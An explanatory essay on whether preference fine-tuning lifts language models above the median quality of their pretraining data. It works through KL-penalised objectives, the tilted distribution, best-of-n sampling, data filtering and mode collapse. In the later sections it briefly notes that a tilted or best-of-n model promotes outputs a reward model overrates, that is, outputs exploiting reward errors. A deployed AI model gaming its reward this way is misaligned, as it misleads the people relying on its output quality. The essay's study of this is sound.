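# Does preference fine-tuning lift language models above the median quality of their pretraining data?

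## What it means to be above the median of the training data

A large language model is a program that takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The longest stage of training, pretraining, adjusts the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The result is a *base model*, which later stages turn into an assistant. One of these stages, *preference fine-tuning*, trains the model towards outputs that people, or models standing in for them, prefer. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique behind the success of ChatGPT.

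Pretraining teaches a model to imitate web text, which varies in quality. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi et al., 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments and buggy code among the things a model learns to reproduce. This raises the worry that a base model is only as good as the middling text it learned from, and the hope that preference fine-tuning makes it better than that. Whether it does depends on what the median is taken over, and people who ask the question tend to mean different things by it.

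### Why a perfect imitator sits at the median

Pretraining has an exact target. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, show that the standard pretraining loss differs only by a constant from this quantity, where x runs over texts:

D(data ‖ model) = Σ p_data(x) · log [ p_data(x) / p_model(x) ]

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. A model that drove it to zero would produce every kind of text exactly as often as the data contains it. (With a finite dataset that would mean reciting the dataset, so the useful ideal is a model that matches the wider source the data came from.)

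If such a perfect imitator continues a blog post from the same source after its first paragraph, a judge can pick the better ending, the model's or the blogger's. Both endings are draws from the same distribution, so the model wins half of such comparisons on average, with ties counting as half a win. This 50% win rate is the median baseline, and it is the same for every judge and every idea of quality.

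A model that imitates its training data perfectly produces brilliant and dreadful text as often as the data does, so its outputs are not all mediocre. An output's *quality percentile* is the percentage of a stated comparison group's outputs for the same prompt that it beats. Measured against the training data, the imitator's outputs are spread evenly across the percentiles and average 50. A model's *win rate* is how often a judge prefers its output to a competitor's for the same prompt. If the judge ranks texts consistently, the win rate equals the model's average percentile among the competitor's outputs. A model can have a win rate above 50% even if most of its outputs are below the median. For example, a model that lands at the 45th percentile 60% of the time and at the 95th the other 40% has a win rate of 65%.

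Win rate is easier to justify here than most measures. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) prove in *Preference learning made easy* that it is the only score that respects both the preferences in comparison data and the frequencies of prompts and outputs, up to an increasing rescaling of the preference probabilities. Under their definition, the evaluator must choose the prompts, the competitor, and the judge that supplies the preferences before a win rate can be computed.

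The baseline also assumes sampling from the model's unaltered distribution, but software usually alters it, most often through *temperature*. A temperature T raises each next-token probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. The 50% figure assumes T = 1, which leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower values favour likelier tokens, and as T approaches zero, the software always picks the likeliest one.

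### One story, three comparison groups

Suppose a fine-tuned model is given the prompt "Write a short story about a boy and his pet" and returns 500 tidy words in which the boy loses his dog, finds it again and learns something about patience. Is this story above the median of the training data?

The dog story is almost certainly above the median of the whole pretraining corpus. Much of any web crawl consists of product listings, cookie notices and half-finished forum threads, and a judge who values clean prose would rank the story above most of it. This median is a low standard and a slightly odd one, since it's hard to say what it means for a story to be better than a shipping policy.

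The second group is what the base model itself would produce for that prompt. A base model treats the request as the opening of a document, and many documents that open this way continue with more writing prompts, a worksheet, or a reply telling someone to do their own homework. Lambert (2026) gives a real example of this in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. The base model Llama 3.1 405B, asked to continue "The president of the United States in 2006 was", answered George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. The dog story should do very well against this group, partly because many of the base model's continuations would not be stories.

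But this group changes with the prompt. If the base model is given the first page of a prize-winning story instead, it will imitate prize-winning fiction. Many of the imitations will be botched, but some may be much more interesting than the story about the boy and his dog, which could now rank below the median.

The last group is what people write when given the same task, and the result depends on which people are chosen. The same 500 words might be better than what nearly all ten-year-olds and a fair share of adults paid by the piece would write, but worse than the work of almost any published short-story writer. One text, rated by one judge, can therefore be above the median of the corpus and of the base model's outputs but not of professional authors' work. The mathematics of fine-tuning applies most directly to the base model's own outputs, because fine-tuning starts from them. It is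 not enough to determine how a model compares with human writers.

### Filtering moves the corpus median

Even the first group is less fixed than it sounds, because developers discard most of the web text they collect before training. Lambert says they usually gather and filter 10 to 20 times more data than they use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes each stage of filtering. Reflection's English web pool began at 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut it to 47.0 trillion, rules on features such as document length cut it to 14.9 trillion, and a quality classifier kept the top 45% of that, or 6.7 trillion. By the classifier's ranking, the last step alone puts the median of the remaining text at about the 78th percentile of the 14.9 trillion tokens. Reflection then trained the model on the best tiers about twice each, which raises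 the median further. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model released with all its data, reports a steeper version of the same technique that discards the bottom 40% of web text and repeats the top 5% seven times.

So a base model that perfectly imitates its filtered data is already imitating text well above the median of the web. How far above, and in what respect, depends on the filter. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a widely used filter that scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value and keeps those at 3 or more, which leaves 1.3 trillion tokens out of 15 trillion. The scoring instructions favoured school-level knowledge, and the pages it keeps lean towards education and history and away from entertainment and business. It could easily remove an excellent film review. Other filters assess several aspects of quality separately. *CuraWeb* (2026)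 drops any document that falls short on writing, coherence, completeness or safety, which reduced one corpus from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) keeps only documents above the corpus median on all three of factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. A document can be above the median on one of these measures and below it on another, in which case it has no single rank.

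There is also decent evidence that the scores measure something narrower than quality. Developers commonly train a classifier to tell a small trusted set from the raw crawl, then keep the pages it scores highest. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) point out that this score rises with the ratio of a page's probability in the trusted set to its probability in the crawl. A page can therefore score well by being unlike the crawl. In their experiments, stricter filtering mostly improved the model's results on test questions but often made it worse at predicting the trusted set. They conclude that the classifier picks up something close to style or subject matter.

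Reflection's own test supports the same conclusion. It ran two standard classifiers on a small set of pages that its staff had labelled good or bad, and measured how often each ranked a good page above a bad one. The FineWeb project's classifier did so 52% of the time and its main rival 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The test was harsh, since Reflection picked difficult cases such as well-written pages on taboo subjects.

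### Real base models can fall below their data

Base models imitate their training data imperfectly, and they tend to err by spreading a little probability over nonsense. Pretraining minimizes the forward KL divergence, which penalizes this error only lightly but heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to text that does occur. When sampled at T = 1, a base model therefore occasionally picks an odd token and then has to continue from that mistake.

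Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) report measurements consistent with this in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*. They had Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, write counterparts to 2,000 human texts from 11 domains at a range of sampling settings. At a temperature of 1, the model's vocabulary was roughly as varied as that of the human texts. The perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable text is under a language model, was 38, against 14 for the human texts. At 0.9, perplexity fell to 11 and the vocabulary was less varied than the human one. At 1.1, perplexity passed 600 and the text was becoming gibberish.

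Improbable text isn't necessarily bad, so judgments of quality matter more than probability. *Auxiliary-Hyperparameter-Free Sampling* (2025) compared 50 continuations of Wikipedia passages by Llama-3.1-8B with human-written text. The sampling rule excluded the least likely tokens, which should help the model. Human judges rated the quality of Llama's text better in 4 cases, equal in 36 and worse in 10, a win rate of 44% if ties count as half. The difference between 4 and 10 could well be due to chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, judged the same comparison and rated Llama's text better in 0 cases, equal in 1 and worse in 49, a win rate of 1%.

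Whichever judge is more accurate, the result complicates any before-and-after comparison. Even if fine-tuning makes a model much better than its base, some of that improvement may only bring the model back up to the quality of its pretraining data.

### From base model to assistant

The first step after pretraining is usually *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which continues next-token training on example conversations so that the model answers requests instead of extending documents. Preference judgments come next. In an early experiment, reported in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), labellers read an excerpt from a book with four possible continuations and picked the best. Training on about 5,000 of these judgments worked nearly as well as training on 20,000.

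Human judgments are too slow to guide millions of training steps, so developers train a *reward model* to predict them. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y), and fits the scores so that

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximise

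average reward − β · D(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the *reference model*, normally the model after SFT, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The exact optimum, called the tilted distribution, is the reference distribution reweighted by exp(r/β). *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

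The KL term here takes its two distributions in the opposite order from the one in pretraining, which changes its value. Suppose the reference model splits evenly between two good endings to a story, and the fine-tuned model picks the first 99% of the time. The penalty uses the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the reference, which is 0.64 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). The divergence from the reference to the fine-tuned model is 1.61 nats. As the fine-tuned model's probability of picking the second ending approaches zero, the divergence in the penalty levels off at 0.69 nats, while the other grows without limit. Researchers call a KL divergence "forward" when the target distribution comes first and "reverse" when it comes second. With the reference model as the target, the penalty is a reverse KL.

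Many recent recipes add training on *verifiable rewards*, which replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a sum is right or a program passes its tests. Ettinger and colleagues use SFT, then DPO, then verifiable rewards. Reflection mixes automatic checks with written marking schemes and reward models matched to human judgments. Comparing a base model with a finished assistant therefore measures the combined effect of several kinds of training, and only checkpoints saved between the stages can show how much preference fine-tuning contributed.

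*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) holds that a model fine-tuned on human preferences is still a model of the distribution of human language, slightly skewed towards words that raters would approve of. Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, similarly argues that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. It rejects the stronger claim that such training only changes style, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems has changed how models reason and improved their scores across many tests. On either view, the base model's range of outputs is the natural baseline for measurement.

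### Variety and confidence

A model can raise its win rate by giving every user the same excellent story, so quality figures need to be accompanied by a measure of variety. *Lexical* diversity measures variety in wording, for instance by counting the different words in a passage of a given length. *Semantic* diversity measures variety in meaning, usually by turning each text into a list of numbers and calculating the distances between the lists. Either kind can be measured within a single text, among repeated answers to one prompt, or across prompts. The word measures that Dubois and colleagues used apply within a single text, so a model could match human writers on them while returning nearly the same text every time. Variety across prompts falls when the same phrases and answer structure recur whatever the user asked.

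These measures can disagree, and none is generally accepted. In the user study for *Beyond One Output* (2026), one participant described asking a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido. The participant asked, "Is that similar?", and the study found no shared way to answer.

*Mode collapse* is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few similar answers when many would be acceptable. It doesn't apply to questions with one right answer, such as the capital of France. *Model collapse* is a different failure, the decay that sets in when models train on their own output over successive generations. Huang and colleagues analyse a simple version in which a model repeatedly samples from itself and fits the samples, with no judge or preferences involved. On average, no single step pushes the model in any direction. But under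 a mild mathematical condition, the expected entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are, falls at every step because random losses of probability accumulate.

A model is *calibrated* if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. It may state its confidence in words or imply it through the probability it assigns to an answer. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Training can also target a cruder skill. Reflection gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for admitting ignorance and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering earns a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds one half. A model can learn to follow that rule without being able to distinguish a 60% chance of being right from a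 90% chance.

### Whose quality

The gap between 44% and 1% on the Wikipedia continuations came entirely from changing the judge. Model judges also disagree with each other. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) used several language models to rank text generators and checked two of the rankings against 300 comparisons by nine people. Nemotron-3-Ultra's ranking correlated with the human ranking at 0.67, while MiniMax-M3's was almost unrelated to it. Human raters are the usual standard, but they have their own tastes, which reward models learn from their ratings. One of these may be typicality bias, a preference for familiar text over unfamiliar text of equal merit.

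Every measure of quality therefore depends on who is judging, and two studies with different judges may disagree without either being wrong. Mathematics and programming partly avoid this problem because a checker can count correct answers or record pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. But the checker can't measure whether the explanation was clear or whether a colleague would want to maintain the code.

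## How a reward with a KL penalty raises the quality of outputs

Suppose half of the people who write about some question share a misconception. A model that imitates them will repeat it in about half of its answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) uses a case like this to explain why developers fine-tune on preferences. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception without asserting it, and to recognise common programming mistakes while writing code like the rare good programmer. The training objective has an exact solution, so we can calculate how strongly it can select for better outputs and how much KL divergence from the original model that requires.

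### The tilted distribution

For a single prompt, with y running over the possible outputs, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

Since r(y) equals β · log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log [ π(y) / ( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β if the terms in the denominator added up to one. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β), makes them a proper distribution:

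π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z − β · D(π ‖ π*)

Training can't change Z, which depends only on the reference model, the reward and β. The objective is therefore highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*, the tilted distribution. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and credits the interpretation to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022).

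Suppose the reference model gives the story of the boy and his dog a dull ending 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time, and the good ending scores 2 points higher. The tilted distribution produces the good ending 23% of the time with β = 2, 45% with β = 1, and 86% with β = 0.5. Only the difference in reward matters, because Z cancels any constant added to every score. Two good endings with equal rewards would keep their original proportions relative to each other.

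The KL penalty is essential because without it, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the optimal model puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring output, even if the reward is perfect. With the penalty, the model keeps some, but not all, of the reference model's range of outputs.

The theorem partly answers whether fine-tuning raises quality. The factor exp(r/β) rises with the reward, so the share of outputs above any score never falls. If the reference model's outputs differ in reward, the tilted distribution has a win rate above 50% against it when outputs are compared by reward. This holds for any β and any distribution of rewards.

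### Conditioning on a good output

The same formula describes a Bayesian update. In Bayes' rule, a prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of some evidence, then rescaled, gives an updated probability. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior and the statement "this output is good" as the evidence. They shift the rewards so that none is above zero, which makes exp(r(y)) a number between 0 and 1, and interpret it as the probability that y is good. Bayes' rule then gives

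P(y | good) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z

This is the tilted distribution with β = 1. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

A smaller β makes the evidence stronger. With β = 0.5 the likelihood is squared, as if two independent judges had both called the output good. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the same range, from a modest update under a strong penalty to an update on nearly certain evidence under a weak one. In the extreme case of an absolute rule, such as that a chatbot must never swear, conditioning removes every output with a swear word and leaves the rest in their original proportions.

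When β = 1 and the reward model was trained on comparisons, the tilt multiplies the reference model's odds of producing one output rather than another by the odds that the first would be preferred. A 2-point lead in reward corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The good ending in the example started at odds of 1 to 9, so the tilt raises its odds to 0.82 to 1, a probability of 45%.

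Korbak and colleagues argue that the Bayesian view separates two kinds of failure. The developer may choose a bad target because the reward misjudges outputs, or training may fail to reach the target. The theorem describes the target but doesn't guarantee that a particular training run will reach it.

### Reaching the same optimum without a reward model

DPO starts from the solution and works backwards. Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the two models:

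r(y) = β · log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β · log Z

Z is a sum over every possible output, so nobody can calculate it directly. But a reward model's prediction depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and β · log Z is the same in both. It cancels, leaving

P(judge prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ( β · log [ π*(y₁) / π_ref(y₁) ] − β · log [ π*(y₂) / π_ref(y₂) ] )

Rafailov and colleagues train the language model itself to make these predictions match people's recorded choices. Each step gives more weight to pairs the model currently ranks wrongly. If the preference formula is correct and there is enough data, the result is the tilted distribution for the reward behind those choices. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this task, and matched or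 beat it on summaries and dialogue.

### From rewards to percentiles

A reward score means little by itself, but if the rewards follow a known distribution, the tilt converts into percentiles. Suppose the rewards of the reference model's outputs follow a normal distribution, and measure them in standard deviations from their mean. Their density is proportional to exp(−r²/2). The tilt multiplies it by exp(r/β), and completing the square gives

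−r²/2 + r/β = −(r − 1/β)²/2 + constant

So the tilted rewards follow the same bell curve, moved up by 1/β standard deviations. The KL divergence between two such curves d standard deviations apart is d²/2 nats, which here equals 1/(2β²) nats.

With β = 1, the fine-tuned model's median output is one standard deviation above the reference mean, at the 84th percentile of the reference model's outputs, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.5 nats. With β = 0.5, the median output is two standard deviations above the mean, near the 98th percentile, and the divergence is 2 nats. These divergences are totals for the whole output. Over a 500-token story, 2 nats averages 0.004 nats per token, so a large gain in quality needn't visibly change most individual word choices.

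The win rates are lower, at 76% and 92%, because a few poor outputs can pull the average percentile far down, while the best can't rise past 100. About 16% of the fine-tuned model's outputs still fall below the reference median with β = 1, and about 2% with β = 0.5.

The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. If the standard deviation of the rewards is s, the shift is s/β standard deviations, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The shift also varies between prompts because the spread of scores does. If the reference model's outputs all score about the same, the tilt hardly changes their probabilities. On a prompt with widely spread scores, the same β could move the median output close to the top of the reference model's outputs.

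When rewards are normally distributed, the gain in standard deviations equals √(2 · KL), so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. Korbak and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL throughout RLHF, and say their Bayesian account had yet to explain it. Normally distributed rewards produce this pattern at the optimum. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the gain can't exceed a fixed multiple of √KL if the rewards have sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme scores are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.

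There is also an exact formula that works for any distribution of rewards. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that

gain in average reward = β · [ D(π* ‖ π_ref) + D(π_ref ‖ π*) ]

Under the tilt, log [π*(y)/π_ref(y)] equals r(y)/β − log Z. Averaging this over the tilted distribution and over the reference distribution, then subtracting the second average from the first, gives the formula. The paper presents the formula as disproving the √KL rule, which is a bit strong, since both give a gain of 1/β when the reward is normally distributed. The gain can also be rewritten in a form that needs only samples from the reference model. In the paper's tests, fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough for a stable estimate, though small values of β needed more. A developer could therefore estimate the most that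 fine-tuning could achieve on a given reward before fine-tuning the model.

### Best-of-n

Best-of-n gets a similar improvement with no fine-tuning. It draws n outputs from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. If no two outputs tie, each draw's percentile is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The best of n falls below a level t only if all n do, which has probability tⁿ. Its percentile u therefore has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average is

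∫ u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n+1)

Best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n+1) against a fresh output from the reference model, because each of the n+1 draws is equally likely to be the best and n of them belong to best-of-n.

The density n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio of best-of-n's probability to the reference model's at percentile u. Averaging its logarithm over the outputs that best-of-n returns gives the KL divergence. The average of log u under this density is −1/n, so the divergence is

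ln n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = ln n − (n−1)/n

The table compares best-of-n with the tilt and with a filter that keeps only the top half of the reference model's outputs. The rows for the tilt assume normally distributed rewards, and the other rows assume no ties.

| Method | Win rate against the reference | Percentile of the middle output | Outputs below the reference median | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
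| Best of 2 | 67% | 71st | 25% | 0.19 |
| Top half only | 75% | 75th | none | 0.69 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 76% | 84th | 16% | 0.50 |
| Best of 4 | 80% | 84th | 6% | 0.64 |
| Tilt, β = 0.5 | 92% | 98th | 2% | 2.00 |
| Best of 16 | 94% | 96th | 1 in 65,536 | 1.84 |
| Best of 64 | 98.5% | 99th | practically none | 3.17 |

Only the filter guarantees an output above the reference median, but best-of-4 has a higher win rate for less divergence. All of the filter's divergence comes from removing the bottom half of outputs, and it does not favour the 99th percentile over the 51st. However, the filter can need fewer draws. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) analyses a version that draws outputs until one passes a threshold, which takes two draws on average when the threshold is the median, compared with four for best-of-4.

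### When the usual formula overstates the cost

Researchers had long used ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference model. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper bound, and give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, best-of-n almost always returns the better output, and its divergence levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.17 nats for n = 64 and keeps growing with n.

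The win rate levels off too. Once best-of-n always returns the better output, half of its comparisons with the reference model are ties, so its win rate can't exceed 75%. In general, the win rate also can't exceed n/(n+1).

Whether this matters depends on how likely the reference model is to repeat an output. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n−1)δ nats. When a model writes a story and the most likely version has a one-in-a-million chance, the error at n = 64 is under 0.01 nats. The error can be large for a question with a short answer. Beirami and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 9B on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" and found that the formula was far too high even when n was about 20. Published comparisons that relied on the formula therefore made best-of-n look worse than it was, at least on prompts of this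 kind.

### How close best-of-n is to the best possible trade

The tilt gives the highest average reward for a given KL divergence. Because the win rate is the average percentile, the tilt also gives the highest win rate when an output's percentile is used as its reward. Best-of-n comes close to this optimum. Best-of-4 has an 80% win rate at a KL divergence of 0.64 nats, while the minimum for that win rate is 0.62. For best-of-16, the difference is only about 0.002 nats. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reaches the same conclusion in general terms and shows that best-of-n is essentially RLHF with a transformed reward.

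The best-of-n density n·uⁿ⁻¹ equals n · exp((n−1) · log u), so best-of-n is the tilt for a reward of log u, where u is the output's percentile, with β = 1/(n−1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that the two match exactly only for rewards of this form, up to a change of scale and a constant. Unlike the ordinary tilt, best-of-n depends only on how outputs rank, not on how far apart their rewards are, so its win rate is the same on every prompt where no outputs tie.

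Best-of-n raises average reward slightly less than the tilt does at the same divergence. With normally distributed rewards, best-of-4 raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations, and the matching tilt raises it by 1.13. For best-of-16 the figures are 1.77 and 1.92. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that the two methods become close as outputs get longer, for a simplified model whose tokens are independent. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to text in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones. Both results measure the gap per token and let n grow exponentially with length, so they have little bearing on best-of-16 for a long essay.

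With few possible outputs, best-of-n can be clearly worse than the tilt. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three outputs, whose probabilities are 75%, 20% and 5% and whose rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 gets an average reward of 0.24, while the tilt gets 0.32 at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n raises the probability of the second output too much, because that output beats the most common one. It catches up with the tilt only when n reaches about 50. The paper's remedy is to pick one of the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β), which approaches the tilt as n grows.

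Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested best-of-n on real models, with n up to 10,000, and found that its average reward was at or near the theoretical limit. They used a 1-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer harmful prompts safely. They also trained both models with PPO and GRPO, a related algorithm, and picked the best run from a wide search of settings. Both algorithms fell well below the limit at every divergence tested. These were small models with two rewards, and better training might close the gap. But the result is a good reason to treat the table's percentiles as a ceiling for fine-tuning at a given divergence, and to expect actual runs to land lower.

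However, fine-tuning can move much further from the reference model than sampling can. Under strong assumptions, *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) equates best-of-n sampling with a β of roughly the standard deviation of the rewards divided by √(2 ln n). With a correction term, best-of-64 corresponds to a β of about 0.45 standard deviations. Without that term, halving β requires raising n to the fourth power, from 64 draws to nearly 17 million. Similarly, by the divergence formula, reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws per prompt.

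### What the percentile is a percentile of

These percentiles rank outputs against the reference model's outputs for the same prompt, so the theorem doesn't directly compare anything with the pretraining data or with human writers. A model can reach the 84th percentile of a weak reference model's outputs and still write worse than most people.

A rough calculation shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose the reference model does as well against human text as Llama-3.1-8B did in the Wikipedia comparison described earlier, quality follows a bell curve of the same width for the model and for people, and the reward is the judge's score. Fine-tuning with β = 1 would then raise the win rate against people from 44% to 71% by the human judges' standard, but only from 1% to 5% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. With β = 0.5, the win rates would rise to 90% and 18%.

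The percentiles are also measured by the reward used in training, so if that reward overrates an output, the tilt promotes it just as it would promote a better one. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) shows that best-of-n can still be optimal for the true win rate when the reward model usually ranks typical outputs correctly and n is well chosen. If n is too large, best-of-n starts to pick outputs that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

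Finally, the tilt multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so it can't produce an output whose reference probability is zero. In principle, this rules out very little, because a language model gives every token some probability unless the sampling software cuts off the unlikely ones. Even a brilliant story that no human has written has a tiny probability under almost any model.

The divergence sets a more useful limit. Suppose a developer wants half of the stories about the boy and his dog to have the dog as narrator. A divergence of 2 nats allows this only if the reference model already writes such a story at least once in about 220 attempts. With 10 nats, once in two billion is enough in theory. But reinforcement learning has to sample an output before it can reward it, and no ordinary training run would sample such a rare story by chance.

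### Repeated rounds

Developers can get around much of this practical limit by training in rounds and making each finished model the reference for the next. With the same reward and the same β, the second round multiplies by exp(r/β) again:

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(2r(y)/β)

If each round of training uses the previous round's model as its reference, k rounds give the same result as a single round with β divided by k. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β = 1. After four rounds, the mean reward has risen by four standard deviations and the model is 8 nats from the original, although each round moved it only 0.5 nats from that round's reference. The penalty in each round covers only the latest step, so it no longer limits the total distance.

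The same applies to best-of-n if a model learns to imitate its results. Gui and colleagues developed a method for training a model to match the best of n draws with a single draw, as did Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025) in *BOND*. If the imitation is perfect, taking the best of 4 from a model that already imitates best-of-4 is equivalent to best-of-16 from the original model, and a third round makes it best-of-64. Three rounds take 12 draws per prompt instead of 64. Each new model would beat its predecessor 80% of the time, and the win rate against the original would rise from 80% to 94% to 98.5%.

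Repeated rounds help most with rare outputs. Suppose the best stories make up one in 10,000 of the reference model's attempts. They would make up about 10% after five perfect rounds of best-of-4, and about 81% after seven. Real training can't follow this schedule exactly, because four draws would nearly always miss such a story in the first round. It depends on good stories sharing features with great ones, so that rewarding the good ones makes the great ones more likely and gives later rounds a chance of drawing them.

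Ordinary reinforcement learning already works somewhat like this within a single run, because every update starts from the current model. Only the penalty against a fixed reference ties the run to its starting point. Huang and colleagues prove that when rewards are simply right or wrong, an ideal update leaves the relative probabilities of the right answers unchanged. In real updates, sampling misses some right answers by chance, which shifts those probabilities, as it does when a model trains on its own output. Errors in the reward also build up, since after k rounds an output that the reward overrates has received the same undeserved boost k times.

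## Why the same objective narrows the range of outputs

Researchers often find that fine-tuned models give less varied answers than the models they started from. The usual explanation is the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose a target distribution has two separate peaks, or *modes*, and we can approximate it only with a single bell curve. Reverse KL averages over the approximation's outputs, so it heavily penalises outputs that are rare under the target but barely penalises missing a peak. The best curve therefore sits on one peak. Forward KL averages over the target's outputs and heavily penalises missing any of them, so the best curve stretches across both peaks and the gap between them. For this reason, researchers call reverse KL "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mode-covering".

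The penalty in preference fine-tuning is a reverse KL divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) both attribute the loss of variety to this penalty and propose replacements.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intuition depends on the bell curve being too simple to match the target. A model flexible enough to match the target exactly has zero divergence from it in both directions, so minimising either divergence leads to the same distribution. Language models are far more flexible than bell curves. Maximising reward with a KL penalty amounts to matching the tilted distribution, so the variety of a model's outputs depends mostly on how varied that distribution is, and perfect training will produce a single peak if the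 tilted distribution has only one.

### The odds between two outputs

Dividing one output's probability under the tilt by another's cancels the constant Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

The final odds between two outputs depend only on their starting odds, the gap in their rewards and β, the weight of the penalty for departing from the reference model. Suppose a maths problem has two correct solutions with the same reward, one using algebra and one using geometry, and the reference model writes the algebraic one nine times as often. Because the rewards are equal, the odds stay at 9 to 1 for every β. Weakening the penalty makes wrong answers less likely, but it doesn't make the geometric solution more common relative to the algebraic one.

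GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. The reference model already failed that standard, and the tilt preserves its imbalance. The imbalance can be huge for long outputs because the odds at each choice multiply. After ten 9-to-1 choices, always taking the common option is about 3.5 billion times as likely as always taking the rare one.

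Unequal rewards narrow the range far more. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two stories, and one scores 0.1 higher. With β = 0.01, the higher-scoring story becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. With β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, it becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely.

A gap of 0.1 can reflect near indifference, because for a reward model trained on comparisons it means judges would pick the higher-scoring story 52.5% of the time. The tilt multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by the odds that judges prefer the first, raised to the power 1/β. If judges split 60 to 40 between two endings that started out equally likely, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and β = 0.1 makes the preferred ending about 58 times as likely as the other. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves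 that when groups of people disagree, RLHF and DPO can amplify the majority's preference by several orders of magnitude.

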